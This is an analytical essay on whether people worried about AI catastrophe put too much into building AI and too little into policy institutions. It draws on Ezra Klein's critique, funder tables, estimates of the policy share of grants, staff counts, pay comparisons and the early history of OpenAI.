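# How people worried about AI risk divide their resources between building AI and building policy institutions

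## The charge of inconsistency and what it takes to judge it

Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of researchers, company founders and philanthropists have said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many of them work at or have funded frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general models. Far fewer have built policy institutions, meaning lasting organisations that develop, explain or promote public policy on AI.

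In July 2023, Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who had covered Washington policymaking for many years, said it was "weird" for people who say they worry about AI risk to put so much into developing AI and so little into "policy shops that have the relationships". He was speaking to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Klein said he knew many such people inside AI companies who were building the systems that terrified them and who admitted that they could not stop the competition between firms, but he knew few who had set up in Washington. He described himself as very friendly to this community and accepted that some of its members should work inside the companies, but he suspected that the others were there mainly because AI is fun to work on.

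### The argument and the replies to it

Klein was talking, not writing a proof, and he left some steps for the listener to fill in. In full, the charge needs four premises:

1. People concerned about AI risk believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want to make one less likely.
2. They put far more money and labour into building AI than into policy institutions.
3. Some of that money and labour would lower the risk more if it went to policy institutions instead.
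4. Anyone who wants to lower a risk, and could lower it further by moving resources, is irrational to leave them where they are.

It follows that these people are acting irrationally, or that lowering the risk is not really what they are after.

Klein himself came close to denying that people hold the belief in premise 1. He said that someone who would devote their life to the problem, but not if it meant living in Washington, is "not that afraid". If so, such people are consistent, but less afraid than they say they are. The charge of inconsistency also does not apply to the company employees who have never called AI catastrophic.

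The allocation in premise 2 is also open to dispute. Much of the money in frontier AI companies comes from large technology firms and investors who never claimed to be worried about AI risk, so a company's whole budget doesn't show the priorities of its worried staff. Anyone measuring the allocation also has to decide whether to count safety researchers at AI companies as building AI. Klein gave no count. He likened the imbalance to a figure Wiblin had mentioned earlier, about 100 to 1, but that was Wiblin's guess at the ratio of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) to safety research. It leaves out policy work and covers everyone in the field, worried or not.

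Klein allowed an exception for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that had received money from people in this community. He thought the money had been well spent because Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen to announce his plans for AI there. Wiblin later corrected this, noting that Schumer had spoken at a different think tank with a similar name, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSET is still an example of the community funding a policy institution, but the correction removes most of Klein's evidence that the funding worked.

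Most of the serious replies are objections to premise 3, that policy institutions would do more good. Wiblin's first was that in a "fast takeoff", where AI abilities leap ahead in a short time, people inside the companies will make the decisions that matter, so it helps to have worried people there. Klein had conceded much of this earlier in the conversation, saying that in a near-vertical takeoff policy would lag so far behind that little would remain except hope. His charge therefore depends on slower takeoffs, which he considered more likely. Wiblin's second reply was that until recently most people in the community had expected no serious interest from mainstream politics. This explains the allocation more than it justifies it, and Wiblin himself called the pessimism a "massive blunder". Three other objections to the premise are that a company may simply replace anyone who leaves, that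 a good engineer may make a poor lobbyist, and that policy institutions may lack the staff and managers to use more money well, a limit that funders call absorptive capacity.

Premise 4 treats many people as a single decision-maker, but nobody decides the overall split. A funder may back few policy groups because she expects other funders to back them, while they expect the same of her. The resulting allocation can be bad without any one person being to blame.

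### The organisations and their legal forms

Many of the people in this dispute come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out where money and careers do the most good. One of its main funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. That sum covers every cause it supports, including malaria and farm animals, not only AI.

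Coefficient Giving also makes an argument relevant to premise 3. It says that frontier AI companies get the rewards of better AI immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on others. It concludes that competition leads these companies to spend too little on safety, and that donors should fill the gap in both safety and governance.

The two companies that matter most here are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Policy institutions include think tanks such as CSET and CSIS, which publish research for officials; advocacy groups, which press for particular laws; and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose experts test new models.

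In the United States, a private group's legal form determines what it can do with a donor's money. The table draws on a chart by the IRS, the federal tax agency. Two of the forms are named after sections of the tax code. A super PAC is a type of political action committee.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors can deduct gifts from taxable income | Yes | No | No |
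| Lobbying on legislation | Limited | Yes, even as the main activity | Limited |
| Spending to elect or defeat candidates | No | Yes, if not the main activity | Yes, without limit |

Think tanks are usually 501(c)(3) charities. By default, the IRS considers all the circumstances, including staff hours and money, when judging whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. A charity can choose a numerical test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limits on lobbying spending: 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of anything further, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under this test, a think tank that spends $5 million a year can spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $50 million can spend up to $1 million, or 2%. A donor who wants a particular bill to pass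 soon runs into that ceiling and has to give to a 501(c)(4) instead, without a tax deduction, so a single total for "policy money" hides how much of it can legally go to lobbying.

Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains. An individual may give an ordinary PAC at most $5,000 a year, but a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. However, under the Federal Election Commission's advisory opinion *AO 2024-01* (2024), an outside group may consult candidates on a door-to-door canvassing programme and pay for it without the cost counting as a coordinated expenditure. The Campaign Legal Center's *CLC, CREW Sue Federal Election Commission to Strike Down Unlawful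 Advisory Opinion* (2026) announced a lawsuit against that opinion in May 2026. Super PACs must name their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

### Why a lopsided total settles little

If a careful count found a hundred dollars going into AI development for every dollar going to policy institutions, part of that ratio would reflect prices. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing hardware, while a policy institution mostly needs salaries and an office. Klein recalled a cryptocurrency policy group in Washington, with perhaps a dozen staff, that became important when Congress took up the subject because the group was already there. A household that spends $20,000 a year on rent and $40 on smoke alarms is not obviously careless about fire. Similarly, whether people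 worried about AI risk are spending inconsistently depends on whether more money for policy institutions would help.

The household comparison fails in one respect, because paying rent does not make a fire more likely. If the next dollar spent on AI development makes a catastrophe more likely, withdrawing it helps even when nobody has a better use for it.

Suppose ten people concerned about AI risk do safety work at an AI company, and two work at a policy institution. If each point stands for the same small cut in the probability of catastrophe, the ten at the company produce 100 points in total and the two in policy produce 12. That is an average of 10 points per person at the company and 6 in policy, which seems to favour the company.

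Marginal value is the good done by the next person to join a field, or by the last one who joined. It usually falls as a field grows, because people tend to take the most useful tasks first. Suppose the ninth person at the company adds 3 points and the tenth adds 2, while a third person in policy would add 4 and a fourth would add 2. Moving the tenth person to policy loses 2 points and gains 4, which raises the total from 112 to 114. Moving the ninth as well loses 3 and gains 2, which lowers the total to 113. The best split is therefore nine to three, which is lopsided and still rational. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* makes the general point that the area deserving the most resources overall may not be the best place for the next unit.

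All this assumes that the tenth person's work lowers the risk. If that person instead speeds up AI development and so does 2 points of harm, moving them to policy gains 6 points, and having them stop work altogether gains 2.

### Replaceability

The example also assumes that a post stays empty once someone leaves it, which is often false. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the job equally well. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) advises people to judge a job by the difference in outcomes between taking it and not taking it, rather than by its direct effect.

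A fair comparison has to account for who else could fill each job. If the company can replace its tenth employee, Ben, with someone who adds 1.5 points, it loses only half a point when he leaves, and the case for moving gets stronger. But the policy institution may have had another applicant. If that applicant would have added 3 points, Ben's 4 points add only 1 to what the institution would have had anyway, and the net gain from his move shrinks to half a point.

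People who hold harmful jobs like to argue that they are replaceable. If Ben does 2 points of harm and his replacement would do the same, his leaving achieves nothing, so he may as well stay. 80,000 Hours once used a version of this argument as a partial defence of taking such jobs, but apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for presenting the idea too simply. If Ben leaves, the company may fail to fill the post. If it does fill it, the replacement will usually be worse at the job than Ben, and so do less harm. The person who would otherwise have Ben's job will also work somewhere else, and that work has its own effects. Even if a replacement would do half as much harm as Ben, his staying in a very harmful job would still add a great deal.

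The displaced person's values also matter, as *Replaceability with differing priorities* explains. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company may displace an applicant who cares much less about catastrophe. At a small policy nonprofit with a clear mission, the runner-up may care just as much as the person hired, so the discount for replaceability could be small for the company job and large for the policy one. Nobody can say in general how large the discount is, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do without you.

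### Comparative advantage

People differ in what they are good at. Suppose Ana is the company's ninth employee and Ben is still the tenth, the company would not replace either of them, and the policy institution has one useful opening.

| | Adds at the company | Would add in the policy post |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |

Ben should take the policy post, even though Ana is better at both jobs and would do more good in policy than where she is. Together they produce 7 points if he moves and 6.5 if she does, so Ben has a comparative advantage in policy. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines a person's comparative advantage as the job with the highest impact once people take account of the possibility of coordinating. The coordination condition matters because if Ana is going to take the policy post whatever Ben does,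 he should stay in his current job.

Personal fit is a respectable reason for a gifted engineer to remain an engineer, if someone else will do the policy work. It is a much weaker reason for a donor to fund AI development, because money can be spent on policy work regardless of the donor's own skills or temperament.

### What would count as rational

For judging Klein's charge, an allocation is rational if moving a dollar or a person from one use to another would not be expected to lower the risk. Where returns diminish, this means the last dollar spent on each funded use reduces expected risk by about the same amount. The same is true of people, after accounting for their skills and for who would otherwise do their jobs. An allocation can meet this standard with any ratio between the total resources for building AI and those for building policy institutions.

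Testing small shifts of resources is not always enough. Two people in Washington might achieve nothing and twenty a good deal, in which case a third hire would look worthless even if hiring eighteen more would be worthwhile. *Concave and convex altruism* describes an extreme thought experiment in which each extra dollar does more good than the one before, so a donor might do best in expectation by betting everything on red at roulette. It suggests that giving as a whole probably does not work like that. But a single new institution could, so the test has to cover large shifts as well as small ones.

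Because the test uses the word "expected", the verdict also depends on the date. Klein argued that AI companies had been freer to choose their own course a few years earlier, but that by 2023 parent companies and large investors were making more of the decisions, and the opportunities for influence had moved to Washington, Brussels and the state capitals. If he was right, the same division of money and people could have passed the test in 2018 and failed it in 2023. For the earlier years, the verdict depends heavily on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that governments would take an interest. Wiblin said that most people in the community had not expected it, and Klein replied that he could have told them it would happen.

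## Counting the money and the people on each side

For every dollar that philanthropists give to AI policy work in 2026, companies and investors will put something like $1,800 into AI. That figure counts all AI investment as building AI. Counting only companies whose leaders have signed a statement on extinction risk lowers it to about $360. Hardly any of the money that people concerned about AI risk give away themselves goes to building AI. Within the safety field, other kinds of safety work get perhaps six dollars for each dollar that policy gets.

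The two larger ratios use a round assumption for company spending, and the policy figure is an estimate with a wide margin of error, so only the rough size of each ratio means much. Even that means very little unless the reader knows whose money the ratio includes.

### What the funders give

Donations are easier to count than company spending because most large funders publish some information. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what each is expected to give in 2026. Manifund is one of the thirteen, and runs a website where donors choose between public project proposals. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

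| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
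| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| Sum of the rows | $566M | $1.85B |

By these figures, giving grows more than threefold in a year. For comparison, Manifund's database of AI safety funding lists $3.5 billion in grants since 2007.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the 2026 sum, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose other funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The community's low giving to policy therefore largely reflects the decisions of one couple and the staff who advise them.

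Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's website. Lightcone Commons, which pools several donors' money and has outside evaluators recommend grants, expected about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed and become the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund thinks overlaps like these do not change the overall picture. The totals support this view, since leaving out Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund lowers the 2026 sum by $108 million, or 6%.

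### What the billion covers

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a much bigger source of error. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI. Coefficient Giving says in a job advertisement that its Global Catastrophic Risks division expects to move a combined total of around $1 billion in 2026 across its funds for AI and for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

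However, in September the head of that grantmaking gave a different account. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people, and supporting the groups that do so. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Separately, it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far that year.

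The two statements are consistent only if plans grew during the year, which is quite possible. If the billion includes biosecurity, Coefficient's AI giving is about $850 million or less. It is unclear from the September account whether the billion includes policy grants. If it covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, adding policy grants could bring total AI giving to well over $1 billion.

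Published grants do not give a reliable total for AI risk funding. For 2026 so far, Manifund counted $240.6 million in grants from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $46.3 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, about $287 million together. The public list omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The 2025 figure of $409 million also combines the two funds, and $85 million of it came from the smaller fund, which is not restricted to AI.

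Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* also uses the figure "more than $1 billion", but for the organization's 2025 giving to all causes. A reader who mistook this for AI giving alone would wrongly conclude that AI giving had not grown.

Other entries for 2026 are also uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. It had not published a list of them by November, and the $250 million figure is Manifund's estimate. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, has taken down the page announcing its $200 million target. Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

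A stricter count would use $850 million for Coefficient, $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, 2025 giving for Longview and Macroscopic, and only the $60 million the Astralis Foundation had raised by August. It would also leave out the five funds most likely to be passing on someone else's money. That would come to about $1.2 billion, still more than double the 2025 total, so funding has grown even if part of the billion is for biosecurity.

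The table also leaves out frontier companies' spending on their own safety research and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It doesn't include the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group and funder that gave $7 million in grants in 2025, or the $250 million worth of computing power that the chip maker NVIDIA has promised to provide over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

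### How much of it is policy money

Funders do not publish a total for policy, so anyone who wants one has to go through the individual grants. In May 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 158 grants for 2025, and a search for the word "policy" found only three. They went to RAND, a large research organisation that advises governments; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and Training for Good, for a policy fellowship. This search probably undercounts the fund's policy grants.

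The count was much too low. A reply to it listed five more grants of over $1 million each, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Most of these grants' titles do not contain the word "policy". A search for "governance" would have found two of them but missed Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks.

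Reading the grants' titles and amounts works better. The list that Open Philanthropy kept before it changed its name includes 24 consecutive grants from around the start of 2025, which sort roughly as follows.

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 8 | $14.1M | 50% |
| Data and research on AI trends | 2 | $7.7M | 28% |
| Technical safety, testing, training and other | 14 | $6.1M | 22% |

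The policy row consists of $5.4 million for the Oxford initiative, $3.4 million for GovAI in two grants, $2.3 million for Global Shield, and smaller grants to SeedAI, Good Ancestors Policy, Training for Good, and a project on AI chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology. The middle row includes $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $3.6 million for MIT researchers to study AI's trends and impacts. This row is harder to classify because officials use such research, but it contains no policy proposals. Counting this row as policy research would raise the policy share to 78%.

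These 24 grants don't establish that half of Coefficient's AI money goes to policy. They add up to $28 million, less than a tenth of what the fund lists for 2025, and they cluster in a period when several governance groups were due for renewal. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $1 million in November 2024 and $3.4 million the following February, so a count that starts in January looks quite different from one that starts in November. The list does show that the three-grant figure is wrong. Even without the journalism centre, adding the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to the eight makes at least eleven policy grants, if all eight date from 2025.

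Those eleven give a minimum for the year. The eight grants and at least $1 million for the Center for a New American Security come to $15 million, about 5% of the $324 million in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. That minimum is low because it leaves out grants whose size is unclear and any that both counts missed.

The count depends heavily on how grants are sorted, as a grant to RAND shows. In September 2025, RAND received $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that develops tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. The work is technical, but its stated purpose is to inform policy, and a member of Coefficient's governance and policy team recommended the grant. Sorting grants by the team that recommended them makes Canary a policy grant and raises the floor to nearly 8%, while sorting them by the work they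 fund leaves it out.

Two other methods give higher figures. If Coefficient's $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 left out governance, subtracting it from the $409 million in the two funds leaves $58 million, or 14%. This estimate is crude because some of the remainder has nothing to do with AI, and commitments are not the same as published grants. The other method counts staff. Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, from autumn 2025, describes a governance team of eleven, and Manifund counted 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams a year later. Eleven out of 43 is 26%, but the team has probably changed size since, and a member of a policy team may well grant less money than someone who funds computing power for technical labs.

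A policy share of 5% to 25% covers these results, and 15% is a reasonable working figure. If all the funders in the table gave 15% to policy, the total would be about $85 million in 2025 and $280 million in 2026. Shares of 5% and 25% would put the 2026 total at about $90 million and $460 million. Applying Coefficient's share to the other funders is a guess, and it may be too low, because Astralis names international cooperation and governance capacity among its main purposes, and governance is the only AI programme that Macroscopic names.

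The policy share could rise or fall quickly. Coefficient's governance team said in 2025 that it aimed to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the coming years, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says the organization expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026. It has since set up a separate team for US AI policy and expects that team's new grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. But its technical grants are growing at least as fast, and the Resolution grant alone is more than half the size of the estimated policy total for 2026, so the policy share could fall even as policy spending grows.

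### The three ratios

The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. If we assume that all AI investment comes to $500 billion a year, it is about 270 times the $1.85 billion of safety giving and about 1,800 times the $280 million of policy giving. Each additional $100 billion of investment would add about 54 to the first ratio and 360 to the second.

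This count includes money from investors who never claimed to be worried about AI risk, and much of the hardware runs existing products rather than training new models. It is also easy to count the same computers twice, because when a cloud company builds a data centre and an AI company rents it, the builder's capital spending and the tenant's computing bill pay for the same machines.

A narrower definition includes only the companies whose leaders have said they are worried. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. If the three organisations together spend $100 billion in a year, the ratios fall to 54 to 1 against all safety giving and 360 to 1 against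 policy giving.

Deciding what to count is difficult here too. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Hassabis does not control Alphabet's budget. Including all of Alphabet's data centres could multiply the total several times because one subsidiary's chief executive signed the statement. Elon Musk did not sign it, but he signed an earlier open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and later founded the AI company xAI. Whether xAI belongs in the total depends on which document you use.

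The last definition counts only the resources that concerned people direct themselves. Almost none of their giving goes to building AI. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is an exception, because it spends more of its wider AI budget on beneficial uses and on accelerating AI than on safety. But the safety funders' grants overwhelmingly pay for research, training and policy. If policy gets 15% of these gifts, everything else gets 5.7 times as much. The ratio is 19 to 1 if policy gets 5%, and 3 to 1 if it gets 25%.

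| Whose money counts as building AI | Assumed total | Per dollar of all safety giving | Per dollar of policy giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment | $500B | $270 | $1,800 |
| Companies whose leaders signed | $100B | $54 | $360 |
| Concerned people's own gifts | near zero | near zero | near zero |

All of these figures use the 15% policy share. The $1,800 becomes $5,400 with a 5% share and $1,080 with a 25% share, so uncertainty about which grants count as policy matters about as much as the choice between the two company definitions.

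Investments fall between gifts and company budgets. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and investors choose where their own money goes, just as donors do. A fair count of the money that concerned people direct should include such investments but list them separately from donations, since the investor may get the money back and give it away later.

### Why investors' money could not have gone to a think tank

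Most of the $100 billion in company spending could not have gone to policy groups in Washington instead. Pension funds and venture capital firms manage other people's savings and have to seek a return on them. A think tank organised as a charity can't offer one, because it has no shares to sell and may not distribute profits. If Anthropic had never existed, its investors would have bought shares in something else.

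A fund might put $10 million into an AI company because its managers expect to get $15 million back, a gain of $5 million. Giving the $10 million to a think tank would leave the fund $10 million worse off and breach the managers' duties to their clients. A comparison of dollar totals doesn't show that the people who could invest in AI companies were quite different from those who could donate to think tanks.

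Money from customers is also hard to redirect. A company that earns $1 billion from subscriptions and spends it on computing could in principle give some of it away, but its subscribers paid for a product, and its shareholders would object to giving away a large share. Its managers can redirect a small discretionary part of the budget, such as grants and political donations, without changing the nature of the company.

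A founder who believes AI could be catastrophic, and who persuades investors to put $1 billion into building it, has still caused $1 billion to go into AI that might have gone into shopping apps. Company capital therefore counts toward what concerned people have caused, but it is poor evidence of what they preferred, because those investors would not have funded policy work instead. Klein's charge of inconsistency is about preferences, so the right starting point for assessing it is concerned people's own gifts and careers. The larger totals matter if the worry is that these companies have made a catastrophe more likely.

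Shares in AI companies become possible donations once their owners can sell them or give them away, and a great deal of future giving may come from this source. Philanthropic money also goes into business, as when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in these companies and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in firms their policy grants might affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. This money starts as philanthropy but funds commercial work, so it belongs in the count of gifts only to the extent that the company's work reduces risk.

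Donated money does not move freely either. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of it is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. Anyone recruiting grantmakers has good reason to stress the shortage, but Manifund's staff estimates for the thirteen funders total only about 140 full-time people. That is about $13 million of expected 2026 giving per person, even counting staff who never assess a grant.

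### Counting people

Careers are harder to count than money, but in some ways they are a better test of preferences, because every concerned person has a career to choose and no outside investor, such as a pension fund, has a claim on it.

The usual starting point is Stephen McAleese's 2025 analysis of the field's growth. McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked full time on AI safety, and added them up. His totals were about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical safety work, up from about 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. By his count, the non-technical side grew fivefold in three years while the technical side doubled.

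The method misses organisations that are not on the list and people who work alone, and its staff numbers for large organisations are partly guesses. "Non-technical" also includes people who run courses or do communications, so the number who work on policy full time is probably smaller than 500. On the other hand, a list drawn up around the AI safety field will tend to miss government officials and think-tank staff who work on AI every day but don't see themselves as part of that field.

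Funding provides a rough check on the headcount. A policy employee who earns around $200,000 might cost $300,000 a year, including office space, travel and support staff. At that cost, the estimated $85 million of policy giving in 2025 would pay for about 280 people. That seems compatible with 500 non-technical workers, since some of them do work other than policy and some have other sources of income.

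The counts from 2025 are already out of date. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026, and Coefficient Giving reports that Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million. If $280 million of policy money for 2026 were all spent on that year's staff, it would pay for more than 900 people. But many large grants cover two or three years, so the number at work in 2026 must be much lower. These figures support only a rough estimate of 400 to 900 policy staff funded by this money.

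Frontier AI companies each employ thousands of people, but total headcount is a bad measure of how many concerned people are building AI. It includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, as well as many engineers who think the talk of extinction is silly. No good count exists of the employees who both worry about catastrophe and work to make models more capable. Getting one would require a survey that asked about both, and employees might hesitate to tell anyone, including their employer's researchers, that they feared their own product.

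If 500 people work on policy and other non-technical safety, the frontier companies would need more than 500 concerned people building AI between them to outnumber that group, which seems very likely. A ratio of 100 to 1 would require 50,000, almost certainly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ in total. So the imbalance in careers probably favours building AI, as Klein said, but it is far smaller than the imbalance in company spending. Ratios of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which would require 1,000 and 2,000 concerned builders, are both easy to believe.

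### What the jobs pay

Part of the difference between the money ratios and the people ratios comes from pay. Frontier companies advertise research jobs with base salaries above $300,000 and usually add shares, which have sometimes been worth far more than the salary. The US House of Representatives set a minimum salary of $45,000 for its staff in 2022. Experienced congressional policy staff earn well above that minimum, but less than machine learning researchers.

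Policy jobs at a rich funder pay something in between. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving offered $184,000 a year for a policy adviser and $225,000 for a senior policy adviser, both including an unconditional retirement contribution. For its new policy team in 2026, it offered from $189,000 for a senior program associate to $280,000 for a program officer. These salaries are probably higher than those at most think tanks, because a funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year can afford to compete for staff when its grantees often can't. They are best treated as an upper estimate of what a Washington policy job pays.

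A million dollars would employ two and a half engineers for a year at a salary of $400,000 each, ignoring any shares. It would employ about five of Coefficient's policy advisers, or 22 congressional staff on the 2022 minimum salary. If four such engineers build AI for every policy adviser, the ratio is 4 to 1 in people but nearly 9 to 1 in pay, because the engineers earn more. Including the cost of the computing power they use would raise the money ratio much further.

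The pay gap also affects who is likely to move. If she takes the adviser's job, she gives up $216,000 a year. If she stays, she can pay for somebody else to do the work by giving a think tank $184,000 of her salary, nearly half her income before tax. People who do neither might still care about the risk, but they might also be "not that afraid," as Klein puts it.

Raising policy salaries is one way to narrow the gap, and Coefficient says it encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher pay so they can compete for talent. But a donor cannot simply top up a congressional legislative assistant's salary.

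### Safety staff inside the companies

People who do safety research at frontier companies could be counted on either side. They try to make AI systems reliable and controllable, which is the definition of technical safety research. But their employer pays them out of money it raised to build AI, and their results may help it sell a better product. A researcher who finds out how to make a model follow instructions more faithfully has arguably both advanced safety and helped build AI.

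The most sensible rule is to sort people by what they work on, so someone who tests for dangerous behaviour at an AI company counts as a technical safety researcher, not a capabilities developer. The company can stop the work or keep its results private, which matters for judging how much good the researcher does, but not for classifying the work. By the same rule, the companies' lobbyists and policy staff work on policy, but they don't belong in a count of independent policy institutions because their employers have a stake in the result.

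People argue quite heatedly about whether safety researchers at frontier companies count as building AI, but how much the choice matters depends on the numbers. Suppose 2,000 concerned people work at these companies, 200 of them in safety research, and 500 people do non-technical safety work outside. If everyone at the companies counts as building AI, builders outnumber the 500 by 4 to 1. Excluding the 200 safety researchers lowers the ratio only slightly, to 3.6 to 1.

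Whether safety researchers at AI companies are counted makes more difference to comparisons inside the safety field. With 600 technical safety researchers and 500 people in non-technical work, the technical side is larger by 1.2 to 1. Excluding 200 of those researchers because they work at AI companies makes the non-technical side larger, by 500 to 400. People who disagree about whether the safety field neglects policy may simply be counting these 200 researchers differently.

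The effect on spending depends on whether computing power counts. If the 200 researchers each earn $450,000, their pay comes to $90 million, which is less than a thousandth of $100 billion and barely changes the companies' ratio. If hardware brings their total cost to $1 billion, moving that sum from the building side to the safety side lowers the ratio for signatory companies from 54:1 to 35:1. The ratio of company building to policy giving hardly changes, from about 360:1 to 356:1, because none of the reclassified money goes to a policy institution.

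Coefficient Giving believes that many people who could found new safety projects now work at frontier companies, and would have more impact if they left to start one. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find such founders, with funding that ranges from $200,000 for a very early project to $200 million or more for one ready to grow. A funder with more money than founders to give it to might be inclined towards this view. If even 50 of these people moved into policy, they would add 10% to the 500 people in non-technical work and reduce the 2,000 assumed to be at the companies by 2.5%.

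## Why the resources went where they did

How to bring more people and money into policy depends on why they went elsewhere. If engineers stay at AI companies because they enjoy the work, warning them about catastrophe again will do little. If funders misjudged politics, they may already be correcting the mistake. The people who made the early decisions left an unusually full record of their reasons, partly because OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk later fought each other in court.

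### The decisions and the reasons given for them

The overlap between worrying about AI and building it is older than OpenAI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter from about 2024, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. MIRI shifted its focus to AGI's dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

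In 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wanted both a laboratory and regulation. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published that year, he called on every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. But in a private email to Musk on 25 May, he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter issue drawn from court records, reproduces the email.

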